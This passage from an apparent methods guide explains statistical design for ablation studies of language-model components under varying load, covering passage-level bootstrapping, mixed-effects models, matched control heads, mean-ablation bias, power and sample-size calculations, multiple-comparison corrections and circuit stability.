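Step 4 is a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much the result would vary in new samples. It has to draw whole passages because items from the same passage are not independent. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer who compares two cat-food recipes over 28 days, measuring 56 meals from only seven cats. A cat that likes one recipe will eat more of it every time, so the extra meals add little information about cats in general. The same applies to items made by filling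 different names into a single sentence template.

Treating items from the same passage as independent can make a weak result look strong. Suppose a study has 20 passages with 50 matched pairs of items each. The true interaction varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.4, and individual pairs vary around their passage's value with a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher treats all 1,000 pairs as independent, the standard error is 0.034, but the correct figure is 0.095. A measured interaction of 0.12 would then appear to be 3.5 standard errors from zero when it is really 1.3.

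### A mixed-effects model

A mixed-effects model estimates the same interaction in a single regression, and copes better with passages that have different numbers of items. It combines fixed effects, which apply to all the data, with random effects, which let individual passages and items deviate. Let A be 1 if the component is ablated and 0 if not, and let L be 1 at high load and 0 at low load. For answers scored as right or wrong, the model is

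log-odds(correct) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂L + β₃AL + (u₀ + u₁A + u₂L + u₃AL) + v

The β terms are the fixed effects. Each passage has its own u values, and each item has its own v. The random intercepts u₀ and v let some passages and items be harder than others. A random slope lets an effect vary, so u₁ lets ablation do more damage in some passages than in others. u₃ is the important slope for a load study, since it lets the load interaction vary between passages.

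The coefficient β₃ is the change in log-odds caused by ablation at high load minus the change at low load. In the invented example from the beginning, ablation lowered accuracy from 95% to 90% at low load, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.47. At high load, accuracy fell from 70% to 45%, which multiplies the odds by 0.35. The ratio 0.35/0.47 is about 0.74, so β₃ is ln(0.74) ≈ −0.30. β₃ is negative because ablation lowers the odds more at high load, and this value corresponds to a load interaction of +0.30.

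If β₃ is zero, the damage is equal in log-odds but can still differ in percentage points, because a removable interaction can be present on one scale and absent on another. β₃ describes a typical passage, so it will not exactly match log-odds calculated from percentages averaged over all passages. If the score is continuous, such as log-probability, an ordinary linear version of the model works, and β₃ is then in nats.

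Leaving out the random slope can produce many false positives. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated experiments with 24 units, such as people or passages, and no true interaction. A correct test should give a significant interaction about 5% of the time. In a design where one of two variables changed within each unit, models with only random intercepts had a false positive rate of 17.0% with 4 observations per condition and 39.5% with 16. With the right slope included, the rate was about 6%.

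Barr also simulated a three-way interaction in which two variables changed within each unit. With 16 observations per condition, models that had a slope for each variable but not for their combination gave false positives 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.7% for models with no slopes. Including only the slope for the combination reduced the rate to 6.3%. In a load study, ablation and load both change within each passage, so the slope for their combination is u₃.

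Barr, Levy and colleagues recommend including every random slope the design allows, to avoid false positives. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object that this can make real effects harder to detect. If a researcher has to simplify the model, Barr's simulations suggest keeping u₃ and dropping other slopes first. Estimating u₃ requires several items per passage at each load, because otherwise the model can't distinguish variation between passages from noise.

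Repeated runs on one item need similar care. In *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, Wei-Jung Huang (2026) removed parts of written instructions, rather than parts of a model, and ran every combination of task, model and instructions three times. Huang merged the three runs by majority vote to avoid treating them as independent, and bootstrapped over the 56 tasks. The mixed-effects model had a random intercept for each task but no random slope for the instructions, which could have made a small effect look more certain than it was. This probably did no harm, since the study found no significant effect.

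### Comparing the component with matched controls

A precisely estimated load interaction could still come from general damage. To test this, researchers have to compare it with the load interaction from ablating matched components. Here is an invented example, in nats:

| Ablated heads | Effect at low load | Effect at high load | Load interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
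| Matched heads, average | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The chosen heads have the larger effect at both loads and a clear load interaction, but most of it also appears when other heads are removed. Only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 is specific to the chosen heads. This three-way contrast is

[E_chosen(high) − E_chosen(low)] − [E_matched(high) − E_matched(low)]

where E is the ablation effect. Again, it isn't enough to show that the load interaction is significant for the chosen heads and not for the matched ones. Researchers need a confidence interval for the contrast.

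The comparison also needs more than one set of matched heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared selected heads with random heads from the same layers in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In OLMo 1B, ablating five selected heads lowered accuracy on a task of choosing between two names by 32 points. Ablating one random set raised accuracy by 5 points, so the effect looked completely specific to the selected heads. But over ten random sets, accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3.

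Xu's results also show why the controls should come from the same layers. On a task of continuing sequences such as days or numbers, the five selected heads in OLMo were all in the first layer, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points. Ablating random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage came from disrupting the first layer rather than from the choice of heads. In Pythia 1B, ablating random sets of heads changed accuracy on this task by between −73 and +1 points, which makes the 38-point drop from ablating the selected heads hard to interpret.

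Xu reports several comparisons as ratios, which become unstable when the control has almost no effect. In OLMoE, intervening on five heads lowered accuracy by 18 points, while intervening on random sets lowered it by 0.5 on average, a ratio of 34. The standard deviation across the random sets was 5.1 points, so the denominator could easily have been several times larger or had the opposite sign. The difference of 17.5 points is a safer summary.

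Sets of components matched for number, layer and size can still disturb the model by different amounts when ablated. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares erasing information about a cue from a model's activations with erasing other directions. In Llama-3.2-3B, one control changed the activations about 1.9 times as much as the real intervention did, so the two effects were not comparable. Another control, which used shuffled labels and made a change of similar size, reproduced most of the effect. A load study should therefore measure how far the ablation moves the residual stream at each load, and include random changes of the same size as controls at that load. If a head's output grows with the number of items, removing it disturbs the residual stream more at high load, regardless of the head's function.

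Controls also have to match within each comparison, not only on average. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures how often reasonable changes in analysis alter the conclusion about where in a model a behaviour arises. Conclusions changed in 73% of comparisons for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the random circuits seemed more stable. But the largest random circuits included every component and could support only one conclusion. Among circuits of equal size, conclusions changed in 27% of comparisons for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones. Similarly, a researcher who ablates more heads at high load has to use larger control sets at high load.

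Even an interaction that exceeds every control shows only what the trained network relies on, not what the task requires. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) removed blocks from a trained network that labels genetic sequences, and also trained new networks without them. On simulated data, removing the blocks after training lowered accuracy by 0.35, but training without them lowered it by only 0.04. In one comparison, ablation also suggested that the blocks' importance changed with task difficulty, while retraining showed almost no change. The networks trained without the blocks had learned to get most of the missing context in another way.

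### An audit of ablation in GPT-2

Juli Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how an apparently simple ablation can go wrong at several points. While auditing existing code for GPT-2, Huang found that it did not remove a single head. In each layer, the 12 heads produce separate outputs z₁ to z₁₂, and the model multiplies each by its own matrix before adding them:

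layer's attention output = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W₁₂z₁₂

To ablate head 3, the code should have set z₃ to zero before this sum. Instead, it set one-twelfth of the entries in the finished sum to zero, which deleted a little of every head's contribution and left most of head 3's in place.

Huang compared the wrong and the corrected ablation on a copying task in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to give the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and no head was among the five most important under both. Huang's corrected code automatically tests that the intervention changes only the requested head's output and that removing the intervention restores the original results.

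Huang measured performance by log-probability instead of accuracy, because accuracy was near its ceiling on one task and at its floor on the other. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying items right, but 0% of a set of simple additions. Log-probability averaged −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on addition.

Huang divided the 200 copying items into two halves to avoid testing heads on the items used to select them. Huang used the discovery half to select the five heads with the largest effects. On the held-out half, ablating these heads one at a time worsened performance by an average of 0.412 nats. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five, excluding the selected heads. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, respectively, and no control set had an effect as large as that of the selected heads. If k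 of B control sets have an effect at least that large, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so here it was 1/1,001, or about 0.001, for each type of control.

However, the evidence that these heads matter specifically for copying was much weaker. Ablating them also worsened performance on additions by about 0.27 nats, even though the model could not do the additions in the first place. Huang subtracted this from their effect on copying, which left a difference of 0.139 nats. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had at least as large a difference (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 items per task, having decided in advance to report it whatever the result. The difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the heads' effect on copying still exceeded that of both kinds of control.

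The two results are compatible, but together they don't support a claim of specificity in GPT-2. The larger run doesn't prove that the heads do general work, either. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the same procedure gave a difference of 0.492 nats, which none of the random sets matched. The specificity comparison also drew its random heads from the whole model, although four of GPT-2's five selected heads were in the first two layers. Xu's results suggest that ablating early heads can do general damage, so random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control.

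The effect on copying was beyond doubt with 100 held-out items, but the difference in effect between two tasks was still uncertain with 500. A load interaction is the same kind of difference, so an experiment that shows a clear ablation effect may still be unable to measure the interaction.

### Syntax heads against random heads

Choosing heads by what they attend to, instead of by their ablation effects, avoids one source of bias but still requires a control. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads in GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They gave the model sentence beginnings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. They then forced the four heads to attend from "is" only to "bed", and measured which noun the model treated as the subject. A score of 1 means the model's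 preference between "blooming" and "made" is the same as when the flower is the only noun, and a score of 0 means it is the same as when the bed is the only noun.

The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the heads have some influence, but the model still usually chose the right subject. To test whether other heads would have a similar effect, Timkey and Linzen applied the same intervention to 500 random sets of four other heads. In each of 100,000 simulations, they picked one random set and drew 48 sentences with replacement from the original 48. The result therefore reflects variation in both the control heads and the sentences. A load study could resample passages and matched heads in the same way to get an interval for the three-way contrast.

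The random heads had the larger effect in 12.32% of the simulations when the researchers compared two chosen words, and in 3.46% when they compared the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. Only the second result is below the usual 5% threshold, but the two differ less than this suggests. The random heads came from anywhere in the model, while the syntax heads were all between the third and seventh of its 12 layers, so part of any difference could be due to layer.

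Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may carry the same information, or that the heads mattered more earlier in training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which follows heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, gives some support to the second explanation. By the end of training in one experiment, ablating these heads did no more harm than ablating baseline heads.

### Averages within or across load levels

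Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, and the mix of prompts in this set can create a load interaction. Suppose a component's average output is 0 at low load and 10 at high load. If 80% of the reference prompts are low-load, the overall average is 2. Replacing the output with this average moves it by 2 at low load and by 8 at high load, so ablation disturbs the model more at high load even if the model uses the component equally at both.

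*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) derives a general rule for the value a component takes under mean ablation. On a scale where +1 is the component's normal value on a prompt and −1 is its value on the matching prompt from the opposite class, the ablated value is 2q − 1 on average, where q is the share of reference prompts from the same class as the tested prompt. In the example, the ablated value is +0.6 for low-load prompts, which is still close to normal, and −0.6 for high-load prompts, which is most of the way to the opposite class. If the reference prompts were split equally between the two classes, it would be 0 for both.

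A balanced average still moves the component's output in opposite directions at the two loads. If the component signals how many items there are, the model would receive too high a count at low load and too low a count at high load, and these errors may not affect performance equally. Taking a separate average at each load avoids this by preserving the count and removing only what varies between prompts at that load. This seems the better default for testing whether the model needs the component's information about particular items. An interaction that appears only with the balanced average would suggest that the component's signal about load causes it. Separate averages also require balanced answers at each load, because an average can otherwise favour the right answer, as may have happened with Mazaheri's question about question marks.

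Prompt length complicates the choice further. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each token position, so the averages at late positions come from few prompts. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average is that prompt's own activation, so replacing the activation changes nothing. If high-load prompts are longer, the ablation could therefore be weakest at the highest load. For some of their other methods, Li and Janson used a single value for all positions from the end of the shortest prompt onwards.

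An unsuitable average can hide a difference as well as create one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests an image model on larger images than it was trained on. When the researchers recomputed the averages for the larger images, ablation did 0.23 percentage points more damage than a control disturbance (interval 0.13 to 0.33). With averages from images of the original size, the difference was about zero. Averages calculated at low load could hide a component's specific effect at high load in the same way.

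### Selecting components on hard items

Searching for important components only on high-load items can produce an interaction from noise alone. Suppose that none of GPT-2's 144 heads affects a task, and that each measured effect has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats. The head with the largest measured effect at high load will show about 0.26 nats, because that is the largest of 144 random errors. Its measured effect at low load will average about zero, since the search did not use those items. The apparent load interaction will therefore be about 0.26 nats, and it would be significant in nearly half of such searches.

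Huang's division into discovery and held-out items removes this bias, because luck on one set does not carry over to the other. But some heads may really matter more on high-load items than on low-load ones, and a search at high load will tend to find them. A held-out test can show that such heads exist, but not that important heads in general matter more under load. To test that claim, researchers could select heads by their average effect over both loads, or by a criterion unrelated to ablation, such as Timkey and Linzen's attention patterns.

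Random control sets do not correct for the search either, because the researcher picked the tested set as the best of many, while each control is a single draw. It is fairer to repeat the whole search after swapping the high-load and low-load labels for a random half of the passages. If the search often finds an equally large interaction in the swapped data, the original result is not convincing.

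Researchers often test components in stages, using each result to choose the next one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates designed for a fixed sample can mislead in this setting, and proposes intervals that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops. A simpler option is to settle on the components and the analysis before looking at a final set of passages.

### Networks with known answers

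A positive control can show that the method would detect a real load interaction, which controls for general damage cannot show. For this, the researcher builds a network in which one part matters only at high load. If the analysis doesn't find that part, its failure to find one in a language model is only weak evidence that none exists.

*Tracr* (2023) builds such networks by translating short, readable programs into working transformers, so the researcher knows exactly what each part does. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) published *TracrBench*, a collection of 121 programs with their transformers. They tried to have language models write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo got only 57 of 101 test programs right, so people had to write the rest.

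*InterpBench* (2024) points out that transformers made with Tracr are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and, unlike trained models, they never store several features in overlapping directions. Its own networks are trained to implement a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. This makes them better for testing for problems such as general damage, which a very sparse network might not show.

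These collections are for testing whether methods find the right circuit, so a load study would probably need its own program. For example, one component could look up the answer in lists of up to four pairs, and a second could be needed only for longer lists. Ablating the second component should then have no effect on short lists and a large effect on long ones. The researcher should also build a network in which a component contributes the same amount at every load but the network makes more errors on long lists. If the analysis shows recruitment in both networks, it is only detecting difficulty.

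Researchers can also look for false positives in networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this as a standard comparison and reports that, for probing, it eliminated some false findings and made many others much smaller. A completely random network answers at chance at every load, so it has no above-chance accuracy for ablation to remove. Researchers can still use it to test measures based on activations, such as how far the residual stream moves at each load. To test measures based on accuracy, they could randomize only one block and check that the rest of the network still does the task at both loads.

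The researcher can run a similar check in the language model under study by taking a component that the task clearly needs and halving its output on high-load items only. This creates a load-dependent loss with a known cause. Running the full analysis on the altered model, with the same passages and controls, shows whether the analysis can detect an interaction of that size.

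## How many items, load levels and models are enough

Before collecting data, a researcher can calculate a study's power, the probability of a significant result if the true effect has a given size. The usual target is 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level, which requires a true effect about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

### The factor of sixteen

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2018) argues that a study large enough to detect an average effect is usually far too small to detect how that effect varies. Suppose a researcher has N items, half at low load and half at high load, and gives half of each group to the intact model and half to the ablated one. If scores have a standard deviation of σ, the standard errors are

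- average ablation effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N
- load interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect because it compares four small groups instead of two large ones. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many items. A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for such an interaction.

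The doubled standard error follows from the design if the four groups are equally large and equally variable. The half-sized interaction is an assumption, and the sample-size factor depends heavily on it. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a follow-up with the same title, works through the three cases below. The last column adds a comparison with detecting the high-load effect alone.

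| Effect at low load | Effect at high load | Interaction | Total items, relative to the average effect | Items per load, relative to the high-load effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times | 12.5 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times | 4.5 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same | 2 times |

A component that matters only under load is therefore much easier to detect than one that matters somewhat more under load. The last column applies when someone has already found an effect on hard items and wants to add an easy condition. For example, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, if a new condition reduces an effect by 70% instead of eliminating it, each group needs four times as many participants as in the original experiment. An experiment with 100 people in two groups becomes one with 800 people in four.

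With a language model, a researcher can reduce these numbers by running the same item with and without the component. This removes differences between items from both standard errors, but the interaction's standard error is still twice the main effect's. Writing each passage in a low-load and a high-load version changes that ratio. If the ablation effects in the two versions correlate at r across passages, the factor of 16 becomes 16(1 − r)/(1 + r), which is about 5 when r is 0.5.

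### Two sample-size calculations

Suppose a researcher measures each item's ablation effect in log-probability. If these effects have a standard deviation of s, and the researcher wants to detect an interaction of size Δ, the number of items per load is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2s²(1 − r) / Δ²

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%. With s = 1 nat, Δ = 0.3 nats and unrelated items at the two loads (r = 0), the study needs about 175 items per load. If the items are matched pairs whose effects correlate at 0.5, 88 pairs are enough.

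Right-or-wrong answers give less information per item. Suppose a paper reports that ablation lowers accuracy from 95% to 93% at low load and from 70% to 55% at high load, with 50 separate items behind each of the four figures. The interaction is 15 − 2 = 13 points. A proportion p has variance p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error is

√[(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 50] = 0.107

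or nearly 11 points. The interaction is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and a study of this size would detect it about 23% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 265 items in each group, or 1,060 in total.

Using the same items for the intact and ablated models can greatly reduce the number of items needed, depending on how ablation changes the answers. If it only turns right answers into wrong ones, 69 items per load are enough. But ablation often corrects some answers too. If it makes 25% of the high-load answers wrong and corrects 10%, and makes 4% of the low-load answers wrong and corrects 2%, the accuracies are the same as in the first case, but the study needs about 180 items per load. A paper should therefore report how many answers changed in each direction, since the four accuracies alone don't determine the uncertainty.

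### Many items from few sources

These calculations assume that items are independent, but researchers often produce many items from one template or passage. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. A small mathematics model's score varied between tests with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates.

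The standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per source and ρ is the share of variation between sources. In Qiu's data, ρ was about 0.74 for the templates but only about 0.03 for software problems grouped by project. A load study needs ρ for ablation effects, which may differ from ρ for scores. If it were 0.2, a study with 10 items per passage would need 490 items per load instead of 175. Using one item from each of 175 passages would give the same precision.

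Having too few sources also makes the uncertainty hard to measure. The bootstrap described earlier, which resamples whole passages, works only if there are enough passages to show how much they vary. Qiu checked how often 95% intervals from this method contained the true score. They did 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20, 85% with 10, and 53% with two software projects.

A pilot study can supply the missing estimate of ρ if the main study cannot include more sources. For the tests with 10 templates, the ordinary standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by 2.77, a factor estimated from 15 other questions, gave 9.4 points, close to the true value of 9.2.

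GSM-Symbolic templates at different difficulty levels can derive from the same original question, and this shared source is easy to miss. When Qiu first split the templates into pilot and held-out sets separately at each level, most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the held-out set. A load study has the same problem if the easy version of a passage is in the discovery set and the hard version is in the held-out set.

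### Why small studies find large effects

In a small study, an interaction is significant only if its estimate happens to be large. In the accuracy example with 50 items per group, an estimate must exceed about 21 points to be significant, although the true interaction is 13. The significant estimates would average about 27 points, twice the true value. A researcher who publishes only significant results will therefore exaggerate the effect even if every experiment is sound.

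Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average size of this exaggeration the exaggeration ratio. This ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below about 50%. At 10% power, as when the interaction needs 16 times the sample, significant estimates are on average more than three times the true effect. At still lower power, they also often have the wrong sign.

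Their main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48% of the time. The 8-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), but other research on birth ratios suggests that any real difference is below 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would be about eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

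Gelman and Carlin recommend taking the assumed effect size from outside the study to avoid planning around an exaggerated estimate. For a load interaction, a researcher could use results from other models or tasks and repeat the calculation for several plausible values. Estimates from small runs tend to shrink when the test is repeated, as the difference between copying and addition did in Huang's larger GPT-2 test.

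### When every item gives the same result

The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), fails when every answer is right or every answer is wrong. If an intervention changes the answer on 8 of 8 passages, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were known to be exactly 100%. A bootstrap has the same problem, because every resample also contains only successes.

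*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the problem extends beyond such extreme results. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies treating an average as normally distributed in large samples. In simulations with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. When questions were grouped by passage, even the formula that corrects for grouping was unreliable in small samples.

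For a single proportion with independent items, several simple alternatives exist. The exact method asks which true rates would make the observed result too unlikely. If the true rate were 63%, the chance of 8 successes in a row would be 0.63⁸ ≈ 0.025, so 63% is the lower end of a 95% interval. The other two methods, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer because the exact interval tends to be too wide, give somewhat higher bounds:

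| Lower end of 95% interval | 8 of 8 | 11 of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% | 100% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 63% | 72% |
| Wilson | 68% | 74% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 66% | 74% |

Anthropic's experiments on unnamed languages and line lengths used 8 and 11 passages. If the swap worked on every passage, that would show it usually works on such passages, but it could still fail on a quarter of them. The swap would have to succeed on all of 72 independent passages to put the exact lower bound on its success rate at 95%.

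Comparing two loads takes even more data. Suppose ablation spoils the answer on all 8 passages at high load and on 4 of them at low load. Only the 4 passages where the results differ are evidence of an interaction. All 4 differ in the same direction, but that would happen by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

### Models as the unit of analysis

A study of one model can support a claim only about that model, however many items it uses. For a claim about language models in general, each model provides one observation. The simplest analysis is a sign test, which counts how many models show a positive interaction. If positive and negative results were equally likely, five models would all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.063, and six with probability 0.031. To pass the 5% threshold, a study therefore needs at least six models if they all agree, and at least nine in total if one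 disagrees.

A t-test also uses the size of each interaction, so fewer models can be enough if their results are very similar. With three models, the average interaction has to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation between models, compared with 1.05 times for six. But three results are too few to check the test's assumption that interactions are normally distributed across models.

Testing more items does not make up for testing too few models. Suppose the true interaction varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and individual pairs of items vary with a standard deviation of 1 nat. Testing 3 models on 1,000 pairs each gives a standard error of 0.17 for the average over models. Testing 10 models on 100 pairs each uses a third as many pairs in total and gives a standard error of 0.10.

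Models from the same family are not fully independent, because they share training data and design. In Gong's N-back experiment, the interaction was negative in 12 of 13 models, which gives p = 0.003 if each model counts separately. But the models come from only three families, and if each family counts once, even complete agreement gives p = 0.25. The appropriate p-value is probably between these two, and adding models from new families would strengthen the evidence more than adding other sizes from the same families.

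### Showing that there is no effect at low load

Suppose ablating a component at low load has an observed mean effect of 0.2 nats across 50 items, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The effect is not significant, but its 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.43 nats, so the component could easily matter at low load.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the researcher who claims there is no effect. The researcher chooses a margin, such as 0.1 nats, and tests whether the effect is significantly above −0.1 and significantly below +0.1. If both results are significant at the 5% level, the effect is too small to matter by that standard. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1.

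The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With a standard deviation of 1 nat, 1.645/√n must be less than 0.1, which requires at least 271 items even if the observed effect is exactly zero. If the observed effect is 0.03, the minimum is 553. An 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero requires about 857 items. Showing no effect at low load can therefore take several times as many items as detecting the interaction.

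The researcher has to justify the margin and choose it before seeing the results, because any effect will fall within a wide enough margin. If the effect at high load is 0.4 nats, a margin of 0.1 nats allows the component to have up to a quarter of that effect at low load. The score also has to be far enough above its minimum for a drop to be measurable.

A study that finds no effect can report how large an effect its test could reliably detect. This is useful but weaker than an equivalence test, which uses the actual estimate to exclude differences above a chosen size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for parts of a model that work specifically with rare or common words and found no reliable evidence of them. The paper reports that its main test had 80% power only for differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

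### Why two loads cannot show a trend

An experiment with two loads can show that an ablation effect differs between them, but not how it changes with load. These three invented patterns, in nats, have the same interaction of 0.3 between 2 items and 8:

| Pattern | 2 items | 4 items | 6 items | 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sudden step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
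| Peak in the middle | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Steady growth would suggest that the model uses the component a little more for each added item, while a step would suggest that some other capacity reaches its limit between 4 and 6 items. A peak might mean that the model stops using its usual method on the longest lists. A third load level can reveal some departures from a straight line, but you need at least four to see both where a step occurs and whether the effect is flat on either side of it.

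*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two tasks instead of two loads. TabPFN is a transformer that predicts values in tables, and each of its 18 layers has three heads for combining the columns. One task was to compute a × b + c from three columns, and the other was to square the sum of 50 columns.

In both tasks, the largest ablation effect came from a head numbered 2, and its size was almost the same (0.076 and 0.074 standard deviations). The head was in the first layer for the simpler task and the seventeenth for the harder one. Gupta and colleagues tentatively attribute the shift to task complexity but say that two datasets cannot establish this as a general property.

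Their caution is justified, because the tasks differ in the formula as well as in the number of columns. Comparing only the two peaks also makes the shift look clearer than it is. On the harder task, ablating head 2 in the first layer still had an effect of 0.066, close to the maximum of 0.074, so a small change in the data could have put the peak back in the first layer. Heads with the same number in different layers are also separate components. A stronger test would keep one formula, such as the square of a sum, and vary only the number of columns over several levels.

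Testing only loads of 2 and 8 items is the most efficient way to estimate a straight-line trend between them. Spreading the test items equally over all four loads requires 1.8 times as many for the same precision. Distinguishing a step from steady growth requires even more, about 436 test items at each of the four loads if the items are unrelated and the standard deviation is 1 nat. Researchers could start with a few loads to establish that an interaction exists, then collect a larger sample to find its shape.

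### Testing many heads, layers and scores

Studies often test every head and report those with significant interactions. If none of GPT-2's 144 heads had a load interaction, about 7 would still be significant at the 5% level. Measuring each interaction in accuracy, log-odds and log-probability raises the number of tests to 432 and the expected number of false positives to about 22. Many of those would be the same head counted more than once.

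The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, this lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00035 and keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The earlier example then needs about 434 items per load instead of 175. A researcher who picks one head in advance runs only one test, so doesn't need the correction or the extra items.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and counts the first k results as significant. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), which ablates heads in models of gene activity, applies this correction to 95 tests across the whole study. Of these, 63 remain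 significant, and one would expect about three or fewer of them to be false positives.

Either correction works only if it includes every test that could have led to a claim. If a researcher tries three scores and five layers but corrects only for the tests in the final table, the actual false positive rate is higher than the stated one. The effects that survive correction are still exaggerated, because a stricter threshold selects for even larger estimates. The researcher still needs new items to measure the size of those effects.

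### Circuits that change with the sample

A researcher might compare whole circuits instead of testing one component at a time, searching for the circuit that does the task at low load and again at high load. A difference between the two circuits is not enough to show that the model recruits extra components under load, because the search can return different circuits even when the load is the same.

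In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested how much a circuit changes with the sample of prompts in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts 100 times, searched for a circuit each time, and compared the connections in each pair of circuits. On average, two circuits shared only 56% of the connections found in at least one of them. Changing the search method sometimes had a larger effect. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the overlap between one method's circuit and a typical circuit fell to 9% on one task and 7% on another.

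Part of the cause is that a connection's importance varies between prompts. In GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues found that its standard deviation was often about half its average. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the error to only about 5% of the average. But faster methods, which estimate importance instead of measuring it directly, added so much noise that the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A search then keeps only connections above some threshold, so small errors can decide whether a borderline connection is included. Rankings of whole heads can be far more stable. In Huang's experiment, ranking GPT-2's 144 heads by ablation effect gave almost the same order on two halves of the items (correlation 0.974).

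Méloux and colleagues suggest, as a tentative minimum, calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 resamples. For a load study, it is more useful to compare the overlap between circuits found at different loads with the overlap between circuits found by repeated searches at one load.

Makou and colleagues made this kind of comparison but varied word frequency instead of load. They used a copying task with four groups of words, from rare to common, and a mixture of all four. They ran three searches for each of five models on each of these five word sets, which gave 75 circuits. In four of the models, accuracy was at least 92.9% on every group, so the groups were about equally difficult.

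Circuits for the same word group overlapped by only 39% to 80%, depending on the model. Circuits for different groups overlapped by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points less. This difference was statistically reliable in all four models, and the circuits for rarer words were also larger. A researcher who looked only at structure could conclude that the models use extra connections for rare words.

However, the extra connections were not specialized. Makou and colleagues added the connections found for only one group to a core that all the circuits shared. This improved performance on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on the group itself. Only 1% to 2% of these connections appeared in all three searches. To check that their tests could detect specialization, they trained small transformers that used different components for two rules, and the tests found the difference.

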